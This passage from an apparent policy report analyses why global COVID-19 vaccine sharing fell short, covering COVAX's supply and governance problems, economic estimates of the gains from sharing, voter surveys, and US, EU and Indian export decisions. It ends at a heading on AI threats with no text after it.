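COVAX still started quickly by past standards, since poor countries had usually waited years for a new vaccine. Its first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, and 42 days later COVAX had delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries.

COVAX depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and lost its most important supplier for poorer countries when India halted exports. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had helped pay to expand the company's capacity, which the Indian government then used to buy doses for its own people. The investment still helped India, one of the 92 countries that COVAX was supposed to support, but the other 91 had to wait.

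Donations from rich countries were slow to fill the gap. *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* reports that by October 2021 high-income countries had promised 945 million doses but delivered only 13% of them, or about 123 million, to COVAX. COVAX could not enforce these promises. Some doses arrived close to expiry, which left health services little time to use them.

| | Target for the end of 2021 | Delivered by the end of 2021 | Delivered by closure in December 2023 |
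|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 2 billion | Almost 1 billion | Nearly 2 billion |
| The donor-funded group | 950 million | 833 million | Almost 1.8 billion |

COVAX fell more than a billion doses short in 2021, but the donor-funded group of countries was only 117 million short. Nearly nine-tenths of the missing doses were meant for other countries, many of which had bought vaccine elsewhere. The annual total understates the harm to the poorer countries, because most of their doses came late in the year. COVAX supplied 79% of the vaccine that reached the group's low-income countries in 2021, so they had few alternatives while they waited.

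By the end of 2023, COVAX had provided 74% of the doses in low-income countries, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). Across the 92 poorer countries, 57% of people had completed a first course of vaccination, but in low-income countries only 36.1% had received at least one dose. By then supply was no longer the main limit. Many people had already caught the virus, and demand had fallen.

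### Crowded meetings and late money

The ACT-Accelerator's founders wanted to avoid creating new bodies, but Cooper and colleagues counted 18 new ones for the vaccine work alone, and at least nine existing ones that the partners had adapted. Together these bodies had more than 550 members. As many as 400 people joined some calls for the donor-funded countries, so most could only listen. Several partners wanted to review even the routine letters telling countries how many doses they would get.

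Responsibility was unclear at the top as well. When Gavi pays the WHO and UNICEF, it normally sets them targets and checks whether they meet them. But both agencies also helped lead COVAX, which made it harder for Gavi to hold them to account. Interviewees in *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’* mostly found COVAX's governance opaque, although some from the private sector thought contracts already provided enough accountability.

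The clearest harm came from a gap between the agencies' jobs. Vaccination requires refrigerators, transport and people to give injections. Until mid-2021, Gavi expected others to handle most of this, with the World Bank providing much of the money and UNICEF much of the practical help. The money came too slowly. In June 2021, Gavi approved $775 million of its own for delivery, but only a small part had reached countries by the end of the year. One organisation responsible for the whole process would probably have noticed the gap earlier.

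In January 2022 the agencies set up a joint team to help 34 countries where less than 10% of people had completed a first course of vaccine. Staff could speak for the team instead of their own employers. RTI International credits the team with new momentum, and coverage in the 34 countries rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023. But coverage across all 92 donor-funded countries rose from 28% to 52% between January and November 2022, a similar gain in less time, as more vaccine reached all of them. The joint team may still have helped, since its countries started far behind and often had weaker health systems, but these figures don't show how much of their gain came from the team and how much from better supply.

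Gavi's board commissioned the review by Cooper and colleagues, and the agencies that ran COVAX commissioned RTI International's, so neither is fully independent, though both criticise the scheme freely. A separate evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator in 2022 had mixed findings. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* reports that survey respondents gave COVAX 7.5 out of 10 for improving access in poorer countries, but almost two-thirds did not want a future scheme to copy how the ACT-Accelerator worked. The survey had only 71 responses, according to the Norwegian government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*, so the exact scores mean little.

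### The African Union's purchases

Countries could also buy vaccines regionally. The African Union set up the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, which ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine in March 2021, enough for roughly a sixth of the continent's population. Cooper and colleagues found that countries felt more ownership of such regional schemes than of COVAX, whose designers had consulted poorer countries very little at first.

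The Trust also gave African governments a second source of supply when COVAX deliveries faltered. In mid-2021 the Trust's leading negotiator, Strive Masiyiwa, accused COVAX of misleading those governments about how much it could obtain. But deliveries under the Trust's contract did not begin until August. African governments willing to pay had also struggled to find anyone who would sell to them early. Buying as a region let them choose their own supplier, but it did not move them ahead of richer customers.

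In the Americas, a long-established regional purchasing fund became COVAX's buying agent, which spared COVAX from building a new system there. The EU bought for its own members and so competed with COVAX for the same doses. Overlap helped in the first case and did damage in the second because the governments behind the two schemes wanted different things.

### A way round the WHO?

Some critics see the ACT-Accelerator as a case of forum shopping. Nautilus Institute's *Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that talks on vaccine cooperation moved from the WHO to the new scheme in spring 2020, after drug companies and the governments that backed them resisted a WHO proposal to pool vaccine technology. The choice of forum may well have affected the result. Industry associations helped found the ACT-Accelerator, and COVAX's contracts did not require companies to share their patents or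 know-how.

Yet the WHO helped launch the scheme and had practical reasons to do so. It controlled little of its own budget, the United States had just suspended its funding, and it had never bought vaccines on a similar scale. Gavi had the donors and the purchasing experience. The people Cooper and colleagues interviewed, most of them from Gavi, also thought Gavi could decide faster and take more financial risk than a United Nations agency. Companies that had refused to pool their technology at the WHO's request would probably have refused again if the talks had stayed at the WHO.

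Fragmentation therefore explains some of the delay in vaccinating people after doses reached airports, and much of the confusion over who was responsible, but little of the shortage in 2021. A single agency with the same budget would have faced the same rich buyers and the same Indian export halt, and it might have started later without Gavi and UNICEF to build on. COVAX also did not fully avoid the quarrel over the WHO, since the Trump administration cited the WHO's influence when it declined to join. The EU had no such objection, but it still bought its vaccine outside COVAX.

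## Why did the self-interest case for sharing vaccines fail to persuade?

Rich governments bought vaccine outside COVAX even though economists and health officials repeatedly told them that sharing it would benefit their own people. The head of the WHO warned that "none of us will be safe until everyone is safe", which Steinert, Sternberg and colleagues (2022) quote in *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South*. If this was right, self-interest alone was reason enough for governments to share vaccine.

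The doses still went mostly to those who could pay. *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Georgieva, Gopinath and Agarwal, 2021) reports that by the end of April 2021, more than 40% of Americans and more than 20% of Europeans had received at least one dose, compared with less than 2% of Africans. By 8 December 2021, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with 50.1% in upper-middle-income countries, 29.8% in lower-middle-income countries and 3.57% in low-income countries, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

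### Variants and trade

The medical argument for sharing was that an outbreak in an unvaccinated country may produce a variant that spreads to vaccinated ones. The economic argument was that outbreaks abroad close factories and keep customers at home, so even a fully vaccinated country would lose suppliers and sales.

RAND Europe's *COVID-19 and the cost of vaccine nationalism*, from late 2020, was an early estimate of the economic damage from vaccine nationalism, in which a government secures vaccine for its own population first. It assumed that countries without vaccine would keep losing business in five sectors that depend on close contact, such as hospitality and transport, and used a model of world trade and investment to estimate how those losses would spread. It estimated that the world would lose $3.4 trillion a year if nobody had a vaccine, and $153 billion a year if only the poorest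 countries lacked one.

High-income countries, together with China, India and Russia, would bear $119 billion of that smaller loss. *COVID-19 and the Cost of Vaccine Nationalism* (Hafner, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) compared this $119 billion with an Oxfam estimate that supplying the poorest countries would cost $25 billion, and concluded that each dollar spent would return about $4.80. The paper gave a range of $1.90 to $12.60, but its highest estimate of the loss, $230 billion, implies a return of only $9.20.

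In early 2021, Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues reached a much larger figure in *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*. They combined a model of infection with data on trade among 35 industries in 65 countries. American builders use Brazilian steel, for example, so an outbreak in Brazil can delay construction in the United States. They estimated that if rich countries vaccinated everyone by the middle of 2021 and developing countries vaccinated only half their people, the world would lose about $4 trillion. Rich countries would bear up to 49% of that loss.

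That is about 14 times RAND Europe's estimate for a harsher case, in which most middle-income and all low-income countries got no vaccine. The result depends heavily on how easily firms can replace a missing part or supplier, so a revised version of *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure.

The International Monetary Fund made the most ambitious case in May 2021. Its staff paper *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Agarwal and Gopinath, 2021) set out a plan to vaccinate at least 40% of people in every country by the end of that year and 60% by mid-2022. The plan would cost about $50 billion, including $35 billion in grants from donors, and bring benefits of about $9 trillion. Donors had already been asked for $22 billion of the grants, so the plan added only $13 billion to existing requests.

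Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, presented the plan at the G20's health summit that month. Rich countries would receive 40% of the economic gains and about $1 trillion in extra tax revenue, according to Al Jazeera's *IMF pitches $50B plan to end coronavirus pandemic*. Georgieva said the plan would probably yield the highest return on public investment in modern history.

### What a single donor would gain

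The return of $4.80 on the dollar was for the richer countries as a group, but each government decides for itself. The table is based on RAND Europe's estimates of what each would gain in a year if the poorest countries had vaccines, the $25 billion cost, and the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to spending.

| Who pays | Yearly gain | Return to the payer per dollar | Result of paying the full $25 billion |
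|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group | $119 billion | $4.76 | Gains $94 billion |
| European Union | $40 billion | $1.60 | Gains $15 billion |
| United States | $16 billion | $0.64 | Loses $9 billion |
| China | $14 billion | $0.56 | Loses $11 billion |
| United Kingdom | $5 billion | $0.20 | Loses $20 billion |

A dollar from the United States would have returned $4.76 to the group but only 64 cents to Americans. If every member of the group had paid in proportion to its gain, the United States would have paid about $3.4 billion and received $16 billion. It would therefore have gained a lot from a deal that bound everyone, but lost money by paying without one. It would have gained the most by free riding while the others paid.

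The European Union is an exception, because on these figures it would have come out ahead even if it had paid for everything. Its $40 billion gain would have been divided among 27 countries. Germany produces roughly a quarter of the EU's output, so its share might have been $10 billion. But the EU was already buying vaccine jointly for its members and could have paid for other countries' doses in the same way, so free riding is a weak excuse for the EU.

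On the IMF's figures, a government that expected just 4% of the extra $1 trillion in tax revenue would receive $40 billion, more than the entire $35 billion in grants. Several large economies could have expected that much, and each would have had reason to pay for all the grants even if no other country contributed, but none did. Either finance ministries did not believe the IMF's estimate, or something other than money prevented them from paying.

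### Doses were scarcer than money

In the first half of 2021, a government that wanted to help other countries quickly had to give up doses its own people were still waiting for. RAND Europe estimated that the United States would lose $480 billion a year if no country had a vaccine, and $127 billion a year if only the countries then developing one had it. The difference of $353 billion a year suggests that delaying its own vaccinations would have cost the United States roughly $29 billion a month.

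Part of that gain comes from the recovery of the other vaccine producers. But even if American vaccination accounted for only half of it, a five-week delay in vaccinating Americans would have cost the United States about $17 billion. That is more than the $16 billion the country stood to gain in a year from vaccinating the poorest countries.

The harm from giving doses away was also easier to see than the benefit. A family knows if a grandparent died while waiting for an appointment, but nobody can identify the person who survived because a vaccination in another country prevented a variant from appearing. Voters who judge a government mainly by deaths at home will notice the death and not the survival. If they also react more strongly to losses than to gains, as Weaver argued, the imbalance is worse.

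### Lives saved abroad, lives lost at home

Watson and colleagues fitted a model of infection to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then increased the number of doses in places that had missed an international target. They estimated that about 599,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the WHO's target of fully vaccinating 40% of eligible people by December 2021, and about 157,000 more if poorer countries had met COVAX's target of 20%.

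Watson and colleagues estimate that reaching the WHO's target would have more than doubled the number of lives that vaccines saved in low-income countries. But they added these doses without taking them from anyone else, so their estimates measure the value of a larger supply, not of sharing a fixed one.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill et al., 2022) simulated redistributing a fixed world supply of vaccine among 152 countries. In the most generous scenario, countries pooled all vaccine from the start of 2021 and divided it according to how many people in each were still unvaccinated. About 1.3 million fewer people would have died worldwide by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income ones. In a rich country that lost 50,000 people that year, a 22% increase would mean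 11,000 more deaths.

Giving priority to the oldest people wherever they lived would have reduced the trade-off, but deaths in rich countries would still have risen by 16%, and the reduction in deaths in low-income countries would have shrunk to 30%.

Rich countries could have avoided most of this harm by keeping restrictions in place for longer. When the model includes these longer restrictions, the world's death toll to the end of 2021 falls from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. But a prime minister would have had to tell voters that their restaurants must stay shut because their vaccine had gone abroad. Moore and colleagues admit that it is highly speculative how far behaviour would have changed in this way.

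A compromise might have been easier to defend. Rich countries could have given two doses to everyone over 65 and then started to share. This would have protected their most vulnerable people and still gotten vaccine to poorer countries fairly early. Waiting until everyone over 40 had two doses would have lost most of the benefit of sharing, because by then the virus had already infected many people in poorer countries.

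*How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* is more encouraging for donors. It concludes that some forms of sharing would not have harmed the regions that produced vaccine. Its model uses air traffic records to link regions and allows for vaccinated people passing on the virus. The model reproduces past infections very closely, but that is limited evidence about what would have happened under a different policy.

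### Was refusal rational?

Governments had some reason to think advocates were overstating what donors would gain. The WHO's warning, taken literally, was wrong, because a vaccinated person kept most of the benefit even while the virus circulated abroad. Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of the lives vaccines saved to the direct protection of vaccinated people, and the rest to effects such as slower spread and less crowded hospitals.

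The benefit from preventing variants was especially uncertain. Moore and colleagues linked the appearance of more infectious variants to total infections worldwide. Both rose throughout the period they studied, so it is hard to tell how much one caused the other. In their model, the Delta variant does not appear until about 35% of the world's people have had the virus. But laboratories later found Delta in samples taken in India in October 2020, before any country had started mass vaccination.

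Vaccinating poor countries first would not have prevented the Alpha variant, since it was first detected in Britain in 2020. Sharing might have slowed the spread of Delta or delayed Omicron, which appeared in November 2021. But in early 2021 nobody could tell a government how many donated doses would prevent one dangerous variant.

The economic warnings also became harder to believe because American output passed its pre-pandemic level by the middle of 2021, when hardly anyone in the poorest countries had been vaccinated. The models could still be right, since they compare output with what it would have been if vaccines had been available to everyone. But a finance minister could see only the recovery, not the extra growth that wider vaccination might have brought.

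Keeping the first doses for old and sick people at home was therefore defensible on narrow national grounds, but the same reasoning does not justify large reserves. Clarke, Roope and colleagues (2021) note in *Public opinion on global rollout of COVID-19 vaccines* that the United States had reserved more than 1.2 billion doses and Canada more than nine per person. Many of these doses did not yet exist, and governments had ordered several vaccines in case some failed. But once enough vaccines had worked, a country could give up its place in the queue for the surplus with little harm to its own people.

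Moore and colleagues found that sharing vaccines would have brought sizeable benefits in late 2021 and early 2022 even if rich countries had first offered two doses to all their own people. Those countries instead used much of their supply for boosters and reserves, which offered some protection against waning immunity and new variants.

### What voters wanted

Leaders who refused to share vaccines could say that voters would punish them for sharing, but surveys only partly support this. In November and December 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked 8,209 adults in seven rich countries whether their government should donate some of its doses to poor countries. Depending on the country, 48% (France) to 56% (Canada) said yes, 15% to 26% said no, and most of the rest did not know.

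Clarke and colleagues did not ask when the donations should happen, and timing makes a large difference. In an April 2021 survey reported in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* (Nair and Peyton, 2022), 67% of Americans wanted enough vaccine for people in the United States even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. A voter can consistently support donations and want Americans supplied first by favouring the donation of leftover doses.

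Nair and Peyton also asked 1,751 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary people who needed a dose. Being American raised a person's chance of selection by 20 percentage points, and being at high rather than low risk of serious illness raised it by 19. Respondents strongly favored Americans, but a large enough difference in need could offset that preference.

Europeans were more willing to put foreigners first. Steinert and colleagues ran a similar experiment in six EU countries with 6,030 people who wanted the vaccine but had not yet received it. Their results imply that, between two otherwise similar candidates, Spaniards would choose the one from a low-income country about 64% of the time. Italians, Swedes and the French also favoured that candidate, and Poles were evenly split. Germans would choose that candidate only about 41% of the time.

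The description of the foreign candidate included a poor healthcare system, so some respondents may have been reacting to need rather than nationality. Timing probably explains part of the German result. The survey there took place in April 2021, at the peak of a wave, when only about a quarter of Germans had received a first dose. The other surveys took place in June, when cases were low and more than half of people had received one. Support for the foreign candidate was also lower in regions with very high case numbers.

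Donations save the most lives early, when vaccines are scarce everywhere, but voters seem least willing to give up doses then, which is a problem for the self-interest argument.

Chinese respondents were the most willing to share. *Attitudes Toward the Global Allocation of Chinese COVID-19 Vaccines* surveyed 10,000 adults in China and found that 75.6% favoured supplying other countries before meeting all domestic needs. China had few infections at the time and its government was promoting vaccine exports, so respondents may have felt little personal risk or preferred not to contradict official policy.

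### Self-interest or sympathy?

If voters had simply failed to understand their own interests, explaining them should have changed their minds. In autumn 2021 Nair and Peyton tested five messages on about 4,200 Americans. Their measure of support combined the share of global vaccination costs that people wanted the United States to pay, their willingness to sign a petition, and how much of a $10 bonus they gave to COVAX.

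A message about economic benefits raised support by 0.16 standard deviations, one about new variants by 0.12, and one about unequal access by 0.11. These effects were small compared with the gap between Republicans and Democrats, which was about one standard deviation. They were also too close together to establish that the appeals to self-interest worked better than the moral appeal about unequal access.

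German voters seem to have cared more about helping people than about protecting themselves. For *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues gave more than 10,000 Germans imaginary scenarios in September 2021 and asked how much Germany should contribute. In some scenarios, leaving poor countries unvaccinated would increase the risk of new variants in Germany, and in some it would shrink the German economy by 5%.

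The median respondent wanted to give about €2 billion. In the researchers' model of these answers, the risk of variants raised the value people placed on contributing by about 16%. The economic threat had no clear effect in that model, though a simpler comparison of averages found a small one. Most of the support was there even when respondents read that Germany would suffer no harm. Roost's thesis tested a self-interest model of donation on 2,569 Germans and likewise found only weak evidence for it.

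Geissler and colleagues also tested for free riding and found none. Support did not fall when other countries gave more, and it did not depend on how many countries took part. Americans cared more about whether other countries took part and shared the cost. In one of Nair and Peyton's experiments, raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 170 increased support for an agreement by 11 points. In another, respondents rejected agreements 60% of the time if the United States had to pay the entire cost.

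### Did leaders underestimate their voters?

Geissler and colleagues conclude that a lack of public support did not cause the failure to share vaccines. The evidence on funding supports their conclusion. The median American in Nair and Peyton's comparison group, who had read none of the messages, thought the United States should pay about 30% of a $50 billion vaccination effort, or $15 billion. That is more than all the new grants the IMF plan required.

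Leaders may have understood voters well enough when it came to scarce doses. Answering a survey also commits people to nothing, and few people have a clear sense of how large a billion dollars is in a national budget. In the same comparison group, 38% said they would sign a petition asking Congress to spend more on COVID-19 assistance abroad. But across the whole survey, only about one in six of those who said this followed the link to send the petition.

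Support of this kind lets a government share vaccines without much fear that voters will punish it, but puts little pressure on a government that would rather not share. None of these surveys measured what politicians thought voters wanted, so we can only guess whether leaders misjudged the public.

Leaders evidently saw some advantage in promising to share. Yet in 2022 Steinert and colleagues found that the EU had still to donate about 25% of the doses it had announced for COVAX, and the United States almost 50%. Falling demand probably accounts for part of that shortfall. But leaders earn praise when they make a pledge, and few voters at home would have checked whether the doses arrived.

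## Which explanation fits best when all face the same events?

The governments that kept vaccines at home in 2021 differed widely in ideology, wealth and foreign policy, so their decisions help distinguish between explanations that all seemed to fit the events of spring 2020. In January 2021 the United States replaced a populist president, but its rivalry with China continued. The same month, the European Union introduced controls on vaccine exports, although few of its governments were populist and most of the buyers it could refuse were friendly countries. That spring India stopped exporting vaccines under the same prime minister who had been giving them away.

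The table shows what each explanation implies for these episodes if it is the main one. The last row adds home-first accountability, the explanation that governments serve their own people first when something is scarce because they answer to those people.

| Main cause | US change of president, January 2021 | EU export controls, from January 2021 | India's export halt, spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
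| No leading power | Broad recovery if the new president is willing to lead | Controls likely while no state organises supply | A halt likely for the same reason |
| Nationalist-populism | Sharp recovery | Few or no controls | Few exports even before infections surge |
| Relative gains | Little change | Controls aimed at rivals | Exports continue where China competes for influence |
| Blame avoidance | Sharp recovery | Controls if leaders face criticism and can blame an outsider | A halt as anger rises, with foreigners as scapegoats |
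| Weak or scattered institutions | Little change | Controls, since nobody can forbid them | A halt, since nobody can forbid it |
| Scarcity and home-first accountability | Little sharing until doses are plentiful | Controls that end when supply grows | A halt when infections surge, then exports again once supply recovers |

Anyone who writes such predictions after the events can fit them to what happened, and some are too easy to meet. For example, almost any export ban fits the weak-institutions explanation, because no international body had the power to stop one.

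### A new American president

On the day he took office, Biden retracted the Trump administration's July 2020 notice of withdrawal from the WHO (Biden, 2021, *Letter to Secretary-General António Manuel de Oliveira Guterres of the United Nations*). Anthony Fauci, his chief medical adviser, said the United States would pay what it owed, stop pulling out the staff it had lent the agency, and join COVAX, Devex reported. Voluntary American contributions to the WHO were more than six times as high in 2022 as in 2020.

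Vaccine policy changed much less. *“You Shall Not Pass” without a Jab* recounts that Trump signed an order in December 2020 giving Americans priority for vaccines made in the United States. Biden kept that priority. On 1 March 2021 his press secretary, Jen Psaki, said he would not consider a request for doses that Mexico's president was about to make, according to KFF Health News' *Biden Not Planning On Helping Mexico With Vaccines*. By contrast, Trump's 2020 restrictions on mask exports had exempted Mexico and Canada.

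On 18 March the White House agreed to lend Mexico 2.5 million vaccine doses and Canada 1.5 million, though Psaki still insisted that "our first priority remains vaccinating the US population" (Euronews, 2021). Axios' *U.S. to send AstraZeneca vaccine to Canada and Mexico* (2021) notes that this was the first time Biden had agreed to share doses the United States had bought. American regulators had not approved the AstraZeneca vaccine, so the loan probably delayed no American's vaccination. It gave Mexico one dose for about 2% of its people. Biden did not promise 75% of the country's unused doses to COVAX until June, when vaccine was plentiful at home (Miller, *Biden announces global COVID-19 vaccine sharing plan*, 2021).

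Relations with China hardly improved. American and Chinese diplomats quarrelled in front of cameras in Alaska on the day of the vaccine loan to Mexico and Canada. Biden kept Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, and in May he gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on where the virus had come from.

Populism and blame avoidance explain the change in US policy towards the WHO well, particularly because Trump ordered a second withdrawal as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. They do not explain why Biden, who was not a populist and had no quarrel with the WHO, held back doses that Americans were not using. Scarcity does not fully explain it either. Officials probably wanted a reserve in case another vaccine ran into trouble, which means they put Americans first to a greater degree than the shortage required. Biden's record also complicates the theory that cooperation needs a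 willing leader, because he was willing to lead by giving money months before he would share doses.

This is still an imperfect before-and-after comparison. Mass vaccination had barely begun when Trump left office, so nobody knows what he would have done with a surplus. American supply also grew quickly that spring, and another president might have given some of it away too.

### Export controls in the European Union

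From 30 January 2021, companies with contracts to supply the EU needed permission to export vaccine made there. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021) explains that some manufacturers had announced they would deliver less than they had promised, and that doses made in the EU might go elsewhere. A company applied to the country where it made the vaccine, and that country normally had two working days to draft a decision. If the European Commission disagreed with the draft, the country had to follow the Commission's opinion. Officials could approve an export only if it did not threaten deliveries under the EU's own contracts.

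Rivalry explains these rules poorly. They exempted COVAX, 92 poorer countries and many of the EU's neighbours, including Belarus and Syria, whose governments were under EU sanctions. They did not exempt Australia, Canada or the United States.

Populism fits the events little better. Speciale, Dendrinou and Follain (2021) reported that on 4 March Italy blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. Populist parties belonged to the governing coalition, but the prime minister, Mario Draghi, was a former head of the European Central Bank. He had just called for a tougher approach to companies that missed deliveries.

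The dispute with Britain looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Britain's contract with AstraZeneca gave it first claim on doses made there, so almost none reached the EU, while the EU went on exporting to Britain. On 24 March the Commission added two tests for authorising exports, which EEAS's *Commission strengthens transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) calls reciprocity and proportionality. Officials now had to consider whether the destination restricted its own vaccine exports and how well supplied it already was. At the time Britain had enough doses for half its population, while EU countries had enough for 10–12% of theirs, according to DW. Threatening to withhold exports until a partner allows its own is a form of reciprocity, which Oye thought could sustain cooperation between states that meet repeatedly.

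By 7 April, the EU's export controls had blocked about 0.3% of the doses companies had asked to export. The EU had approved 531 requests covering 80.1 million doses and refused only the Italian shipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals*. These figures miss any exports that companies never requested because they expected a refusal. By the same date, the White House had agreed to lend 4 million doses.

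The measure could well have been blame avoidance, since it attracted so much attention and stopped so little. Vaccination in the EU was slow, and the measure let EU leaders show voters that they were standing up to AstraZeneca and Britain. But the threat of refusal may also have influenced the company, even though there were few refusals.

Scarcity is the explanation that best fits the end of the EU's export controls. By the European Commission's figures, EU production capacity rose from 24 million doses in January to about 300 million a month by August. The controls lapsed at the end of the year, and the Commission cited faster production and deliveries as a reason. By November the EU had exported over 1.3 billion doses, more than half of what it made, according to EEAS's *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021). Exports on this scale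 rule out a general ban, but they are little evidence that the EU made sacrifices, because many doses went to paying customers such as Japan and Britain.

### India's halt

India's halt to vaccine exports is the clearest test, because little changed except the number of sick people. AsiaNews reported that India exported 63.3 million doses between January and late March 2021, of which companies sold 35.6 million and COVAX received 17.8 million. Taylor (2021) points out in *Will India's export controls doom supply for low- and middle-income countries?* that India had led on donations while richer countries hesitated.

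Then infections in India surged from 68,000 new cases in a day in late March to over 259,000 on 20 April. Exports slowed sharply in March and had stopped by mid-April, according to NDTV's *India's Covid Surge Creates Vaccine Supply Turmoil Far Beyond Its Borders* (2021). Narendra Modi was in office throughout, India's rivalry with China continued, and the rules of the WTO and COVAX stayed the same, so none of these can explain why exports stopped when they did.

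India had been using vaccine exports to win influence among its neighbours, so a government mainly concerned with China would have had good reason to continue them. Brown and Rosier (2023) observe in *COVID-19 vaccine apartheid and the failure of global cooperation* that India gave up much of that goodwill when it paused exports. Of the four main producers, only China was neither restricting exports nor discussing it, according to Axios' *India pauses vaccine exports amid surge in cases*. China may have kept exporting to gain influence, but it also had very few infections at home and so the least reason to keep its doses.

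Blame avoidance shows up in how India acted more than in whom it accused. The Hindu's *India’s COVID-19 vaccine export may be curbed* reported that an official spoke of having to "calibrate" supplies to other countries. The government did not propose a full ban, and a quiet slowdown gives critics less to attack than an announcement does.

The surge was only part of the cause. On 21 February, well before the worst of it, the Serum Institute announced that it would supply India before other countries, according to Fortune (2021). Its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, later compared this with how the United States and Europe had treated their own needs. Exports resumed only in October, long after the wave had passed. India seems to have been waiting for enough vaccine as well as for the end of the emergency.

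### What other comparisons found

Rajesh Basrur and Frederick Kliem's *Covid-19 and international cooperation* (2020) also concludes that each of the main paradigms of international relations explains only part of what happened.

Not every selfish act is evidence for realism. Duck of Minerva's *no, Realism cannot explain the international Covid-19 response* argues that realism is more than the claim that states pursue their interests. It also includes the claims that great powers matter most and that narrowly defined security comes first. India's halt was self-interested, but it did nothing for India's security against a rival.

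Brown and Rosier examined how four common obstacles to cooperation affected vaccine sharing. Two of them, the difficulty of the problem and disagreement about what it was, mattered little, since governments quickly accepted that the world needed vaccinating. Pressure from domestic constituencies mattered most. Doubt about whether others would keep their word grew once some rich countries had bought vaccine directly. Brown and Rosier also blame the influence of drug companies, but lobbying is hard to trace, and they acknowledge that they lack public data for some of their inferences.

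The widest comparison comes from Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. *L'échec de la gouvernance mondiale de la santé publique* (Bucher, Papaconstantinou and Pisani-Ferry, 2022), the French version of the analysis, starts with how countries' separate efforts combine and finds that this changed during the pandemic. Containing the first outbreak was a weakest-link problem. Developing a vaccine depended on the best single effort, which the United States supplied through Operation Warp Speed, a programme of more than $10 billion that supported both American and European companies. The Trump administration funded this while preparing to leave the WHO. A populist government thus provided one of the pandemic's most valuable public goods, presumably because Americans alone would gain more than it cost.

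Bucher and colleagues compare public health with trade, climate, banking and other fields. They class health as having strong incentives to cooperate and a strong legal framework, yet cooperation failed. Banking regulators, by contrast, follow international standards that no treaty obliges them to adopt, because market participants and other regulators monitor them. So neither incentives nor law is enough to explain the results.

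Bucher and colleagues suggest six ingredients instead. Global health had the first two, a shared diagnosis and shared expertise. It was weaker on common principles of action and open reporting, and it lacked both an agreed way to check results and adjust policy and a trusted institution. This helps explain why cooperation went better in science than in trade in medical supplies, but the ratings across policy areas are subjective, as they say. Distrust of the WHO may also have been as much a result of the quarrel between Washington and Beijing as a cause of failure.

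Even their explanation depends on governments being accountable at home. Governments found it very hard to export vaccine before securing enough for their own citizens. Health agencies also answer to governments, so they could not cooperate as independently as central banks did.

### Common causes and local ones

Almost every country faced a shortage of vaccines and had a government that answered first to its own citizens, so these two factors explain why cooperation on vaccines was generally weak. *Between the High Ideals and Reality* points out that Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU bought doses in advance much as the United States did under Trump. Competition also faded as vaccines became plentiful, so *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* treats scarcity as a necessary condition for it.

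The particular leaders, rivalries and political systems involved better explain why the United States gave notice of leaving the WHO, why the G7 could not agree on a name for the disease, and why Chinese officials stayed silent for six days in January 2020. These common causes cannot explain those decisions, none of which involved a scarce good.

The shortage put pressure on all governments, but they had some choice about how to respond. *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?* finds that countries varied greatly in how far they restricted exports in early 2020, and that they often exempted some trading partners but not others.

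The three episodes probably make scarcity look more important than it was in the pandemic as a whole, because all of them involve vaccines in 2021. Tests based on outbreak reporting would give more weight to secrecy and to the WHO's lack of powers. There was also only one pandemic, with two great powers at its centre, and the American presidency changed hands just as vaccines arrived. Scholars also disagree about what they are explaining. *Competing Theories on Global and Regional Vaccine Inequities*, a review from December 2025, found four definitions of vaccine nationalism in the literature.

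### How the causes combined

The same cause can do much more harm in one country than in another. Bolsonaro and Trump both attacked the WHO and threatened to leave it. Trump cut off its US funding in April 2020, calling it "virtually controlled by China", according to Daily Excelsior's *Biden orders US to rejoin WHO, UN chief welcomes re-engagement*. The WHO stood to lose its largest contributor, which had paid about $450 million a year in 2018 and 2019, nearly a fifth of the agency's $2.4 billion annual budget. Losing a country that supplied 1% of the budget would have had little effect on the WHO.

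Most of the damage would not have happened if the president had not wanted to shift blame, or if the WHO had not depended on one donor. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the damage each caused.

India's surge did so much harm abroad for a similar reason. COVAX depended heavily on one Indian company, the Serum Institute, which had supplied 29 million of the 49 million doses COVAX had distributed by early May 2021. COVAX had expected 110 million from the company by that month, according to the South China Morning Post. If COVAX had had several large suppliers, the surge would have done most of its harm within India.

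One government's restrictions can also encourage another's. Poonawalla complained in April that American limits on raw material exports were hurting production of a second vaccine, Fortune reported, and the EU tightened its controls partly because Britain was not sending doses back. Fear of being left behind can spread in the same way. Suppose five rich countries are deciding whether to stay in COVAX and buy through it. The first will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave if one other has left, the third if two have, and so on. All five will leave, but if the first had a different leader and stayed, all five would stay.

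Five governments look equally selfish if we consider only the first outcome, and we might conclude that leaders made no difference. It is still unclear how much the large buyers that stayed outside COVAX were following one another.

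## How does an AI threat differ from a pandemic as a cooperation problem?

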